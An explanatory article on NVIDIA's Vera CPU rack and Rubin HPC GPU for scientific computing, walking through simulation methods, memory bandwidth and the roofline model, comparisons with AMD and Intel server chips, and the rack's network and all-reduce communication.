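# NVIDIA's Vera CPU rack and Rubin HPC GPU for scientific computing, announced in November 2026

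## What NVIDIA announced, and the computing ideas needed to follow it

On 16 November 2026, NVIDIA, the American company best known for the processors behind large AI systems, announced two pieces of hardware for scientific computing, the Vera CPU rack and Rubin HPC. The rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet of 192 Vera CPUs, the company's general-purpose data-centre processors. Rubin HPC is a future graphics processor, or GPU. HPC stands for high-performance computing, which means running large calculations, such as climate or molecular simulations, on many processors at once.

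NVIDIA timed the announcements to coincide with SC26, a supercomputing conference in Chicago. They came four days after Jensen Huang resigned as NVIDIA's chief executive. On the day of the announcements, NVIDIA also released Nemotron for Science, a software package for building AI agents that help with research. An AI agent is a language model that plans steps, runs software tools and uses the results to choose its next step.

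### Three products with three dates

The Vera CPU rack is the hardware product closest to release. NVIDIA aims it at climate modelling, molecular dynamics and other "unaccelerated" workloads, meaning programs that run without GPUs. NVIDIA launched the Vera processor in March 2026 and said then that it was already in full production. The November announcement added a way of packing and networking these chips for simulation.

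The shipping date is slightly uncertain. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (2026), a short summary of NVIDIA's release, reports that Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will ship the hardware from early 2027. But it also puts the start of competition with Intel and AMD "a little over a year" away, and early 2027 was only a few months off when it was published. Early 2027 is the best available date, but a buyer would want to confirm it with the manufacturer.

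Rubin HPC is much further off. *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (Kampman, 2026) and *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) both give 2028. NVIDIA previewed the chip in November, giving a core count, a few features and a list of intended uses. Peddie (2026) notes in *Nvidia Rubin HPC targets scientific simulation* that the company has not disclosed the chip's memory, double-precision speed, power consumption or price.

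Nemotron for Science, by contrast, is already available. It combines an open language model with a chemistry dataset and recipes for further training. The model came out the month before, according to Deutscher, and NVIDIA's release links to a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

| Product | Kind | Purpose | Expected | What NVIDIA has disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
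| Vera CPU rack | Cabinet of 192 CPUs, no GPUs | Simulations that run on CPUs | Early 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St. | Processor count, memory, bandwidth, storage, network, results of its own tests |
| Rubin HPC | GPU | Simulation and data analysis | 2028 | Core count (over 50,000), support for scattered data, generation of GPU link; no memory, double-precision, power or price figures |
| Nemotron for Science | Software and data | Building AI agents for research | Released 16 November 2026 | The model, the dataset and the training recipes |

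### What the names refer to

Rubin HPC is a single GPU, although some coverage has treated it as a whole computing platform built on Vera. TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* describes it as a new part of the Vera Rubin platform, NVIDIA's name for a family of chips and the systems built from them.

The Vera and Rubin names predate the November announcements. In January 2026 NVIDIA (2026) introduced a "Rubin platform" of six chips, including the Vera CPU and the Rubin GPU. By March NVIDIA (2026) was calling it the Vera Rubin platform, with seven chips and five kinds of rack. In June NVIDIA (2026) promoted the same platform to scientists, stressing its double-precision arithmetic. The June announcement concerned the current generation of hardware, not Rubin HPC, though the two are easy to confuse. A reader who confuses them may wrongly apply the rack's 2027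 date, or the speeds NVIDIA has measured on Vera, to Rubin HPC, which is due in 2028 and has no published test results.

The name "Vera CPU rack" is also ambiguous. It is the natural short form of NVIDIA's full name for the November product, the Vera CPU rack-scale platform for high-performance computing, but the short form was already in use for a different cabinet. Supermicro (2026), a server manufacturer, introduced its version of that cabinet in October with 256 Vera CPUs, meant for "agent sandboxes", the isolated environments in which AI agents run code. NVIDIA had shown a 256-processor rack when it launched the chip, and RTTNews' *nvidia launches vera cpu for agentic ai workloads* reports a capacity of more than 22,500 CPU environments at once. With 88 cores per processor, 256 processors have 22,528 cores, so the figure amounts to one environment per core. Those environments run mostly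 independently, whereas the processors in a simulation depend on one another.

### What a simulation computes

A scientific simulation replaces something continuous, such as the air or a piece of metal, with a long list of numbers that a computer can update. Take a metal rod that is hot at one end. A programmer divides the rod into, say, a thousand short cells and stores one temperature for each. Heat flows from warm cells into cooler neighbours, so the program can work out each cell's temperature a moment later from its present temperature and those of the cells on either side:

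new = old + k × (left − 2 × old + right)

Here k is a constant that depends on the metal, the width of the cells and the length of the time step. If a cell is at 20 degrees, its left neighbour at 24, its right neighbour at 20, and k is 0.25, the new temperature is 21. The program does this for every cell, advances the clock by one step, and starts again.

A climate model applies the same idea to a three-dimensional grid, with wind, pressure, humidity and temperature in every cell and much longer formulas connecting them. Halving the width of the cells in all three directions adds detail but gives eight times as many cells. In many methods the time step must also be halved, which brings the total to about sixteen times the work.

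Molecular dynamics simulates atoms instead of cells. At each step, the program adds up the forces on each atom and moves the atom slightly. A step typically covers about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), so simulating one microsecond of a protein's motion takes around a billion steps.

In the rod, each new temperature depends only on temperatures from the previous step. A computer can therefore update all the cells in a step at once, and a supercomputer can give each processor its own stretch of the grid. Each step needs the results of the one before, so the steps themselves must run in order. The processors also have to exchange the values along their borders at every step, so a rack for simulation needs a fast network as well as fast chips.

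### CPUs and GPUs

A CPU has a modest number of large cores (88 in Vera), and each can follow its own sequence of instructions. Much of a core's circuitry is for tasks other than arithmetic, such as predicting which way the program will branch, reordering instructions to avoid delays, and keeping recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. This circuitry lets a CPU run almost any program reasonably well, including one full of decisions and special cases.

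A GPU has far more arithmetic units and far less of this machinery for each. TechSpot reports that the current Rubin GPU has 28,672 CUDA cores. A CUDA core is NVIDIA's term for one simple arithmetic unit, so it makes little sense to compare that number with Vera's 88 cores. The GPU's units work in groups, and each group applies one instruction to many pieces of data at once. If half of a group's data needs one formula and half needs another, the GPU runs the formulas one after the other, with part of the group idle each time. A GPU does very well on the heated rod, where every cell needs the same formula, provided the grid is large enough to keep the GPU busy.

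The main reason for NVIDIA to sell scientists a rack without GPUs is their existing software. Large scientific programs can run to hundreds of thousands of lines, written over decades for CPUs, and moving one to GPUs can take a team years. Some programs also branch too often, or have too little identical work to do at once, to gain much from the move. A GPU needs a CPU to run the operating system and send it work, which is why most Vera Rubin systems combine the two.

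### Double precision

Computers store most scientific quantities as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of digits. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits per number, with one for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits. That gives about 16 significant decimal digits. FP32, or single precision, uses 32 bits and gives about seven. AI models can use much less precise numbers, often of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, so designers of AI chips have a strong incentive to devote circuits to those formats.

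Simulations tolerate less rounding error because they add up many small changes. Suppose a cell is at 300 kelvin and warms by 0.00001 kelvin at each step. Near 300, neighbouring FP32 numbers are about 0.00003 apart, so the computer rounds the sum back to 300. After a million steps the cell should be 10 kelvin warmer, but in FP32 it is still at 300. In FP64 the gap between neighbouring numbers is less than a trillionth of a kelvin, so the result is accurate to many digits.

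Careful programmers can avoid this failure in other ways, and some weather models now use FP32 for much of their computation. But many simulations need FP64 for at least some calculations, and scientists have often validated their codes only in that format. Each FP64 number takes eight bytes of memory, twice as many as an FP32 number.

### Why memory often sets the speed

Before a processor can calculate with a number it has to fetch it, and for many simulations fetching takes longer than calculating. Ian Buck, the NVIDIA vice president responsible for high-performance computing, made this the case for Vera in NVIDIA's release: simulations need CPUs that can "keep large datasets moving". Programmers call a program memory-bound when the arrival of data limits its speed, and compute-bound when arithmetic does. A simple formula, the roofline model, separates the two cases:

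attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The quantities are:

- Attainable speed is the highest rate at which a given program can run on a given processor, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One addition or one multiplication counts as one operation.
- Peak arithmetic speed is the rate the processor would reach if its arithmetic units never waited, also in FLOP/s. It differs between number formats, so for most simulations the FP64 figure is the relevant one.
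- Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can move to and from its memory each second, usually in gigabytes or terabytes per second (GB/s or TB/s).
- Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the program performs for each byte it moves, in FLOP per byte. Unlike peak speed and bandwidth, it depends mainly on the program.

Bytes per second multiplied by operations per byte gives operations per second, so both sides of the comparison have the same unit. People often confuse bits with bytes here, and a byte is eight bits. For example, Deutscher gives the speed of the current link between NVIDIA's GPUs as 3.6 terabits per second, but NVIDIA gives 3,600 gigabytes per second, which is eight times as much.

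The heated rod calculation has low arithmetic intensity. Updating one cell takes five operations. If the neighbours' values are still in the cache, the processor reads one new number from memory and writes one back, a total of 16 bytes in FP64. The intensity is 5/16, or about 0.3 FLOP per byte. Switching to FP32 would halve the bytes and double the intensity, so a memory-bound program can run up to twice as fast in FP32, even on a chip with plenty of FP64 circuits.

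Multiplying two large matrices has a much higher intensity. For n-by-n matrices, it takes about 2n³ operations, while the two inputs and the result together hold only 3n² numbers, or 24n² bytes in FP64. If each number moves between memory and processor just once, the intensity is n/12. At n = 1,200 that is 100 FLOP per byte, about three hundred times the figure for the rod. According to NVIDIA, many simulations in chemistry and materials science spend most of their time on dense, high-precision calculations of this kind. Scientific programs are therefore not all memory-bound, and a chip that is excellent for one laboratory's programs may do little for another's.

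On a graph of speed against intensity, the formula is a sloping line that turns flat at the peak arithmetic speed, hence the name. The corner is where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. Extra arithmetic units don't speed up a program to the left of the corner. Such a program runs faster only with more bandwidth or a rewrite that does more arithmetic for each byte moved.

Real programs often fall short of even the sloping line, because the full bandwidth is available only when a program reads long stretches of memory in order. Processors fetch data in blocks, commonly 64 bytes on a CPU, so a program that needs only one eight-byte number from each block wastes seven eighths of the data it moves. TechSpot describes this problem as the background to Rubin HPC. It says that programs in climate, engineering, genomic and financial work pick a few scattered values out of a huge dataset,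 calculate briefly and repeat, and that the GPU's cores often sit idle in the meantime.

NVIDIA says its design deals with this, but nobody outside the company can yet draw the roofline for Rubin HPC because NVIDIA has published neither the GPU's FP64 speed nor its memory bandwidth. It has published Vera's memory bandwidth, and much of its case for that processor depends on it.

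## The Vera processor: cores and memory

All 88 of Vera's cores are on one piece of silicon, called a die. The complete chip was too large to manufacture as a single die, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so NVIDIA put the memory controllers and the connections to other devices on five smaller dies around the main one. AMD and Intel both sell server CPUs with more cores, but NVIDIA chose fewer, larger cores and an unusually fast connection between them and the memory.

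### The Olympus core

NVIDIA designed Vera's core, called Olympus, for the Arm instruction set, the list of basic operations that the processor accepts. Intel and AMD chips use a different instruction set, x86, so developers have to recompile x86 programs before they can run on Vera. NVIDIA's previous server CPU, Grace, was also an Arm chip, but it used Neoverse V2, a ready-made core design that Arm also licenses to other companies. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* says NVIDIA switched to its own core because it can tune that core to the work it cares about, and because a licence for the instruction set alone costs less than one for a finished core.

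Olympus can fetch 16 instructions per clock cycle and decode ten, while Grace's core decodes six. Decoding translates instructions into operations for the core's internal circuits. AMD's current core, Zen 5, has eight decoders, but each thread can use only four (xpu.pub, 2026). Fetching and decoding more instructions per cycle helps most in programs with many branches, or decision points, and Olympus can predict two branches per cycle.

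Each Vera core can do 12 FP64 multiply-and-add steps per tick, compared with 16 for current AMD and Intel server cores. It has six vector units, circuits that apply one operation to several numbers at once, and each unit is 128 bits wide, enough for two FP64 numbers. The AMD and Intel cores have only two units for this job, but each is 512 bits wide. Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera*, identify the narrow units as one of the chip's two main weaknesses, the other being scientific software that developers have not yet tuned for Arm. They work at the University of Bristol and tested a pre-release chip that NVIDIA supplied. To their knowledge, theirs is the first independent study of the processor's design for scientific computing.

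### Two threads per core

A thread is one sequence of instructions. Each Olympus core can run two, so the operating system lists 176 processors. Cores spend much of their time waiting for memory, and a second thread lets a core keep working while the first waits.

Vera splits each core between two threads, a method NVIDIA calls spatial multithreading. When both threads are active, each gets half of nearly everything in the core except the caches. The threads therefore don't slow each other by competing for arithmetic units, but a thread can't use units the other leaves idle, as it can with Intel's Hyper-Threading, where both threads share the same units. If the second thread has nothing to do, the core detects this and gives the first its full width. Moore and colleagues also describe a firmware setting that divides the vector units only when both threads are running vector instructions.

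Whether a laboratory should use the second thread depends on its program. In the Bristol tests, the effect ranged from nearly doubling the speed of a neutron-transport program to slowing a Fourier-transform test by about 40%. The neutron program spends its time waiting for scattered data. In the Fourier test, the two threads worked on separate data and displaced each other's data from the cache.

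### Caches and the on-chip network

Vera has three levels of cache. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, which reproduces much of an NVIDIA white paper, gives their sizes. Each core has 96 KB for data and 64 KB for instructions at the first and fastest level, and 2 MB at the second. All the cores share a third level of 164 MB, which can hold about 20 million FP64 numbers. A weather model that stores ten quantities per cell would fill it with two million cells, so most serious simulations also need main memory.

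Hardware prefetchers hide some of the delay by fetching data before the program needs it. This is easy when a program reads memory in order but hard when it jumps around, as programs that use sparse matrices often do. Such a program reads a position from a list, then fetches the number stored at that position. Vera's graph prefetcher learns the link between the two reads, so it can look ahead in the list and fetch the numbers early.

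A different prefetcher records the addresses that were missing from the core's cache and replays the sequence when the program repeats it. Many simulation codes repeat sequences this way because they visit the same irregular mesh in the same order at every step. When Moore and colleagues timed repeated jumps through a block of memory, Vera was the fastest of the four chips they tested for blocks up to 128 MB and the slowest for blocks above 512 MB.

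The on-chip network, which NVIDIA calls the Scalable Coherency Fabric, connects the cores with the shared cache and the memory controllers. ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU* describes four switching points, each serving two clusters of 11 cores and two 20.5 MB blocks of the shared cache. The network can carry 3.4 TB/s, almost three times the memory bandwidth.

AMD and Intel divide their cores among several dies, and messages between dies take longer. The Bristol team measured how long one core needs to see a value that another has just written. The slowest pair on Vera took 77 nanoseconds. On AMD's chip, a pair within the same group of eight cores took about 27 nanoseconds, but a pair in different groups took between 130 and 244. Intel's chip came in between. When a simulation's cores must exchange border values at every step, the slow pairs matter most because all the cores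 wait for the last message. Programmers can work around slow pairs by placing neighbouring parts of the grid on neighbouring cores, though they have much less need to do so on Vera.

### The link to a GPU

NVLink-C2C connects Vera directly to a Rubin GPU or to a second Vera. It carries 900 GB/s in each direction, usually quoted as 1.8 TB/s in total. PCI Express is the standard connection for add-in devices. With 16 lanes of the newest version Vera supports, it carries 128 GB/s in each direction, about a seventh as much as NVLink-C2C.

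The link is also coherent, so each processor can read the other's memory directly and always get the latest value. Without coherence, a programmer has to copy data to the GPU, run the calculation and copy the results back. Coherence is most useful in NVIDIA's combined CPU and GPU systems. In a machine without GPUs, the link can still join two Veras into one server with up to 3 TB of memory.

### What changed from Grace

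ServeTheHome sets the two generations side by side, and the largest changes are in the memory.

| | Grace | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Core design | Arm Neoverse V2 | NVIDIA Olympus |
| Cores / threads | 72 / 72 | 88 / 176 |
| 128-bit vector units per core | 4 | 6 |
| Second-level cache per core | 1 MB | 2 MB |
| Shared third-level cache | 114 MB | 164 MB |
| Memory bandwidth, up to | 512 GB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
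| Memory capacity, up to | 480 GB | 1.5 TB |
| NVLink-C2C, both directions | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Power | 250 W | 250–450 W |

Vera has 22% more cores than Grace and 2.3 times the memory bandwidth, so bandwidth per core has almost doubled, from 7.1 to 13.6 GB/s. NVIDIA says each of Vera's Olympus cores completes up to 50% more instructions per clock cycle than a Grace core. Vera can draw up to 80% more power than Grace, so a fair comparison has to include energy as well as speed.

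### Phone memory in a server

Vera's memory chips are LPDDR5X, a low-power type that manufacturers developed for phones and laptops. The processor reaches them over 1,024 data lines, each carrying 9.6 billion bits per second:

1,024 × 9.6 billion ÷ 8 = 1,229 billion bytes per second

NVIDIA rounds Vera's memory bandwidth to 1.2 TB/s. LPDDR chips need short wires to run at this speed, so computer makers have usually soldered them next to the processor. If one failed, the owner had to replace the whole board. Vera instead uses SOCAMM2 modules, small removable cards that press flat against the board close to the processor. Each Vera takes eight, for a total of 256 GB to 1.5 TB. An operator can replace a faulty module or fit larger ones later.

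Besides bandwidth, the main gain is lower power use. In the white paper that GamesBeat reproduces, NVIDIA estimates that a full set of modules uses 30 to 40 watts, compared with well over 100 watts for the memory in many large DDR5 servers. DDR5 is the standard server memory and comes on long plug-in cards called DIMMs. The figures are NVIDIA's own, but a saving is plausible because LPDDR is designed to use little power.

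### Two calculations with the bandwidth

Dividing the bandwidth among the cores gives a first idea of how well the memory can feed them:

1.2 TB/s ÷ 88 cores = about 13.6 GB/s per core

NVIDIA's figure of "up to 14" comes from the unrounded bandwidth. It is an average share, and a single core can take more when others are idle. Moore and colleagues measured 725 GB/s with only 12 cores running, or about 60 GB/s per core. Twelve cores can therefore use more than half of Vera's bandwidth, and many of the other 76 add little speed to a memory-bound program.

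The second calculation takes a simple loop over three long lists of FP64 numbers:

a[i] = b[i] + s × c[i]

For each i, the processor reads b[i] and c[i], multiplies, adds, and writes a[i]. The constant s stays in the core. That makes two arithmetic operations for three eight-byte numbers, or 24 bytes. By the roofline formula, the memory limits the whole chip to:

1.2 trillion bytes per second ÷ 24 bytes × 2 operations = 100 billion operations per second

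At an assumed clock speed of 3 GHz, Vera's vector units could perform about 6.3 trillion FP64 operations per second. The loop would use under 2% of that, so faster or additional cores wouldn't help.

The 24-byte figure is a simplification. Before a processor changes part of a 64-byte block of memory, it usually reads the whole block into its cache, so writing a[i] causes 16 bytes of traffic, eight in and eight out. This raises the total to 32 bytes and lowers the limit to 75 billion operations per second. Some processors detect when a program is about to overwrite entire blocks and skip the extra read.

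This loop is also central to STREAM, the usual test of memory bandwidth. In the Bristol team's run, Vera sustained 1,088 GB/s, 89% of its theoretical peak, compared with 449 for Grace, 553 for Intel's Xeon 6975P-C and 332 for AMD's EPYC 9R45. STREAM counts 24 bytes per step even when a chip makes the extra read, so that chip's score can be up to a quarter below its real traffic. Moore and colleagues do not discuss this effect. If it applied in full to both x86 chips and not at all to Vera, correcting for it would raise Intel's result to 737 GB/s and AMD's to 443, still well below Vera's.

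### Vera's memory against x86 servers

The x86 chips on sale for the past two years are AMD's fifth-generation EPYC, code-named Turin, and Intel's Xeon 6, code-named Granite Rapids. Turin has 12 memory channels, each making 6,400 million eight-byte transfers per second, for a total of 614 GB/s. (Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump* gives 576 GB/s, which would match slightly slower memory.) Tom's Hardware reports 614 GB/s for the 12-channel version of Granite Rapids and 409 GB/s for the cheaper eight-channel version.

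Vera therefore has about twice the bandwidth of either. Intel's chip narrows the gap if the buyer pays for MRDIMMs, a faster kind of DIMM that reads two sets of memory chips at once. Twelve channels of MRDIMMs at 8,800 million transfers per second would provide about 845 GB/s.

But the Vera rack is due in early 2027, when its competitors will include AMD's next generation, Venice. The 256-core version was due in the last quarter of 2026 and the rest of the range in 2027, according to TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*. With 16 channels of MRDIMMs, Venice reaches 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth, a third more than Vera.

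| Processor | Cores | Peak bandwidth | Per core | Memory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Vera | 88 | 1.2 TB/s | 13.6 GB/s | 1.5 TB |
| AMD EPYC 9965 (Turin) | 192 | 614 GB/s | 3.2 GB/s | 3 TB |
| AMD EPYC 9755 (Turin) | 128 | 614 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s | 3 TB |
| Intel Xeon 6980P (Granite Rapids) | 128 | 614 GB/s | 4.8 GB/s | 3 TB |
| AMD EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 256 | 1.6 TB/s | 6.4 GB/s | 4 TB |
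| AMD EPYC 9656 (Venice) | 96 | 1.6 TB/s | 17 GB/s | 4 TB |

The x86 capacities assume one 256 GB module in each channel, and some servers accept more.

NVIDIA often quotes Vera's memory bandwidth per core, and claims in its white paper that the figure is more than four times that of an x86 rival. The ratio depends heavily on which rival it picks. A high core count lowers bandwidth per core, even though the chip's owner can leave some cores idle. The 96-core Venice has more bandwidth than Vera, both per core and in total. Total bandwidth is the better guide for a memory-bound simulation that can use the entire chip. The per-core figure matters more to engineering firms that pay for their software by the core.

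AMD's Venice needs MRDIMMs to reach 1.6 TB/s. With ordinary DDR5 at 8,000 million transfers per second, it gets about 1 TB/s, somewhat less than Vera. NVIDIA puts the memory power of a full MRDIMM server at more than 200 watts, around five times its estimate for Vera. NVIDIA's lead in raw bandwidth therefore looks likely to be short, but its lead in bandwidth per watt of memory may last longer. AMD seems interested in low-power memory too. Its Verano processor, due in the second half of 2027, will use LPDDR5X on the same SOCAMM2 modules as Vera, although AMD (2026) is selling it as a companion for AI accelerators. Intel's Diamond Rapids is also due in 2027, with 16 memory channels and MRDIMMs as fast as those for Venice, as ServeTheHome (2026) reports.

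Vera's clearest disadvantage is memory capacity. A Turin or Granite Rapids server can hold at least twice as much per processor, in standard modules that work in many other machines. Vera can add memory through CXL, an extension of PCI Express, but that memory is much slower. How much the smaller capacity matters depends on how a program uses its data. Vera can read its entire 1.5 TB once in about 1.25 seconds, while Turin needs almost five seconds to read 3 TB. A climate model that goes through all its data at every step would run very slowly if it filled the memory of either machine, so its users would normally spread it over more processors long before that. Some genome-assembly programs and quantum-chemistry codes need one very large memory, and x86 is the safer choice for them.

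Vera's cache is also small compared with those of its new rivals. The largest Venice has 1,024 MB of third-level cache, six times as much as Vera, and AMD plans a version for scientific computing with three times as much third-level cache per core as the standard range. A simulation that fits in such a cache rarely accesses main memory, so Vera's memory bandwidth is no advantage.

NVIDIA claims that Vera has up to 40% less memory delay than x86 under heavy load, when requests queue up and high bandwidth shortens the queue. In the Bristol tests, Vera's main memory was the slowest of the four to respond, but that test follows one chain of reads in which each address depends on the last, so no queue forms. Most large simulations are closer to NVIDIA's case, though a program that follows long chains of pointers through a large dataset, with few of them in progress at once, is closer to Bristol's.

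### Why some simulations still run on CPUs

Many of the rack's "unaccelerated" workloads are older programs that would take a lot of time and money to move to GPUs. Two examples are WRF, a widely used weather model written mostly in Fortran, and OpenFOAM, a popular C++ toolkit for simulating fluids. The standard versions of both run on CPUs, and dozens of groups have added their own physics to them.

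A team that wants to move such a code to GPUs must first find the loops that take the most time and either annotate them for a GPU compiler or rewrite them. Then it has to rearrange the program so that data stays in the GPU's memory between steps, because copying it back and forth can cancel the speedup. Checking the result is also difficult. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding in the last digit, and in a weather model tiny differences grow until two forecasts disagree completely. The team therefore has to show that many runs of the new version have the same statistics as many runs of the old, instead of comparing outputs digit by digit. Afterwards, someone has to maintain the GPU code along with the rest of the program.

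Moving only the slowest part of a model to a GPU often speeds it up very little. The WRF test that Moore and colleagues ran has 600 time steps. In 57 of them the model also calculates how sunlight and heat pass through the atmosphere, and these steps take about nine times as long as the others. If an ordinary step takes one unit of time, the run takes 543 + 57 × 9 = 1,056 units. If a GPU did the radiation calculation instantly, the run would still take 600 units, making it only 1.76 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, the team would have to move almost the entire model, including many routines that each take a few per cent of the time.

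Other programs suit GPUs badly because of what they compute. A common way to simulate neutrons in a reactor is to follow them one at a time and draw random numbers to decide what happens next. On a GPU, part of each group of arithmetic units sits idle whenever the neutrons' histories differ, such as when one scatters and another is absorbed. The calculation for each neutron also reads data from a different place in memory. GPU versions of such codes exist, and programmers have found ways to sort neutrons by what they are about to do, but the sorting adds work and the code has to be extensively redesigned. A CPU core can follow each neutron along its own path without this sorting.

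Moving these programs to Vera takes less work. Most Fortran and C++ code needs only recompiling for Arm, although its owners should still repeat their checks. The exceptions are commercial programs with no Arm version and codes with hand-written x86 vector instructions. NVIDIA claims that tuning for the Olympus core can improve performance by up to a further 39% (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*).

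Programs that have moved to GPUs tend to do the most arithmetic per byte of data. GROMACS, which simulates molecules, and CASTEP, which calculates the properties of materials, both ran faster on Intel's CPU than on Vera in the Bristol tests, but both have GPU versions. Much of the work that remains on CPUs is limited by memory or branching, which Vera handles best, so its narrow vector units are less of a handicap than they first appear. For a laboratory whose main program is heavy on arithmetic and has no GPU version, x86 is still the better place to start.

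## The 192-processor rack and its network

A detailed global climate model would run far too slowly on a single Vera processor, so laboratories spread these simulations over hundreds or thousands of chips. NVIDIA's rack connects 192 processors through a network designed for the traffic between them.

### From the tray to the full rack

The rack's building block is a tray 1U high. U is the standard unit of rack height, 1.75 inches or about 4.4 cm. According to NVIDIA, each tray contains eight Vera CPUs, flash storage and management electronics, so 192 processors need 24 trays. Most of the totals follow from the figures for one processor:

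| | One processor | One tray | Full rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cores | 88 | 704 | 16,896 |
| Threads | 176 | 1,408 | 33,792 |
| Memory, up to | 1.5 TB | 12 TB | 288 TB |
| Peak memory bandwidth | 1.2 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 230 TB/s |
| Flash storage (average share) | 5.2 TB | 42 TB | 1,000 TB |

NVIDIA gives the rack's memory as "approximately 300TB", slightly more than the 288 TB that 192 processors can hold with the largest memory modules. With the smallest modules, the rack would have only 49 TB. NVIDIA gives the bandwidth as "more than 200TB/s", which is cautious for a peak figure but close to what programs might get. The Bristol team measured 1,088 GB/s on one chip, and 192 chips at that rate would reach 209 TB/s.

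Both totals are sums across 192 processors, each with its own memory. A processor reads its own 1.5 TB at full speed but reaches most of the other 286 TB over a much slower network. A program that needs a single, very large shared memory therefore gains little from the rack's total.

The petabyte of storage is about three and a half times the memory. Long simulations regularly save their state to disk as checkpoints, so that they can resume from the last one after a hardware failure. The rack has space for three checkpoints even if a program fills the entire memory, and most programs need to save only part of what they hold in memory.

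Eight processors at up to 450 watts each produce up to 3.6 kilowatts of heat in a tray less than five centimetres high. The full rack's processors produce up to 86 kilowatts, before counting the memory, drives and network. Fans would struggle to move enough air through such thin trays, so NVIDIA uses liquid, which carries thousands of times more heat than the same volume of air. Supermicro describes the usual arrangement in its own Vera rack, where a distribution unit pumps coolant through metal plates on the chips. A laboratory without plumbing for liquid cooling can still buy the processor. Hartware's *Supermicro präsentiert flüssigkeitsgekühltes NVIDIA Vera CPU-Rack mit 256 CPUs für Agentic AI* (2026) mentions air-cooled Vera servers 1U and 2U high.

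The rack takes its chassis, power distribution and cooling parts from the NVL72, NVIDIA's cabinet of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. NVIDIA says this simplifies installation and repair. Data centres that already run NVL72s benefit most, because their technicians know the parts and they already have the pipes and power supply.

Other racks hold more Vera processors. The 256-processor cabinet for AI agents holds a third more, and HPE (2026) sells its own design with 16 Veras per blade and up to 640 per rack. Racks of ordinary x86 servers can also have more cores. heise online's *Nvidia attacks AMD and Intel with ARM server processor Vera* calculates that such servers can fit 160 processors into 40U. With AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, that makes 30,720 cores, almost twice as many as in the Vera rack. But at 614 GB/s per processor, the AMD rack's peak memory bandwidth is 98 TB/s, well under half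 of the Vera rack's. The racks therefore compare as the single chips do, and AMD's Venice will change both comparisons in the same way when it arrives.

### Exchanging the boundaries

Suppose a programmer cuts a three-dimensional grid into cubes and gives one to each processor. A cell in the middle of a cube has all its neighbours in the same memory. A cell on a face has at least one neighbour on another processor. In each time step, every processor therefore does the following:

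1. It sends the values in its face cells to the processors that hold the adjoining cubes.
2. While those messages travel, it updates the interior cells, which need no outside values.
3. It stores the values it receives in an extra layer around its own cube. Programmers call these copies ghost cells or halo cells.
4. It updates the face cells and begins the next step.

The amount of communication depends on the surface of the cube and the amount of calculation on its volume. A cube with n cells along each side has n³ cells in all and about 6n² on its faces, so the share on the faces is roughly 6/n. At 100 cells a side, that is 60,000 cells out of a million, or 6%. At 50 a side, it is 15,000 out of 125,000, or 12%. (The exact shares are slightly lower because this count includes the cells along the edges more than once.)

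Halving the side of each cube takes eight times as many processors. Each processor then does an eighth of the calculation but still sends a quarter of the data, so communication's share of the work doubles. Scientists run into this limit when they add processors to finish the same simulation sooner. If they use the extra processors for a larger grid instead, each cube can stay the same size and communication's share stays at 6%.

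Quantum-X800 is NVIDIA's current generation of InfiniBand, and StorageReview's *HPE Cray GX5000 and AI Factory Get NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists its switches as having 144 ports at 800 gigabits per second each. One port therefore carries 100 GB/s in each direction, about a twelfth of the speed at which a Vera CPU reads its own memory.

In a cube of 400 cells a side with ten FP64 quantities per cell, reading and writing every value once moves 10.2 GB, which takes Vera about 8.5 milliseconds at peak memory bandwidth. The cells on the faces hold 77 MB. If the processor had an 800-gigabit port to itself, sending that data would take 0.77 milliseconds, or 9% as long as the calculation. For a cube of 200 cells a side, the calculation would take 1.07 milliseconds and the sending 0.19, which raises the ratio to 18%. A program can hide most of the sending time by calculating the interior while the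 messages travel, as long as that calculation takes longer than the messages.

The assumption of one port per processor is generous. If all eight processors in a tray shared one port, the exchange could take up to eight times as long, although some of their neighbours would be in the same tray. A buyer should ask how many ports each tray has.

### Adding up one number from every processor

Many simulations also need a result that depends on the whole grid. A fluid program may look for the fastest flow anywhere, because that determines the longest safe value for the next time step. A climate model may add up all the water in the atmosphere to check that none has been lost through a programming error. Programs that solve large systems of equations need such results most often. The conjugate gradient method, a common way to calculate pressure in a fluid, improves its answer in rounds, each requiring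 at least two sums over the entire grid.

Programmers call the operation an all-reduce. Every processor contributes a number and receives the total. The simplest method is to send all the numbers to one processor, which adds them and sends back the total, but the other processors have to wait while 191 messages arrive at the same place.

Recursive doubling is faster. Suppose four processors, A to D, hold the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2. First, A and B swap numbers and each adds the two, giving both 4, while C and D do the same and both get 6. Then A swaps with C, and B with D, and each adds again, so all four have the total, 10.

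Each step doubles how many processors' numbers are in the sum, from two after the first step to 128 after the seventh, so a group of 192 needs an eighth. Since 192 is not a power of two, many programs use a nine-step version instead. In the first step, 64 processors send their numbers to partners among the other 128. Those 128 then do seven doubling steps, and in the last step the partners send back the total. The cores within each processor can add up their own numbers beforehand through the shared cache.

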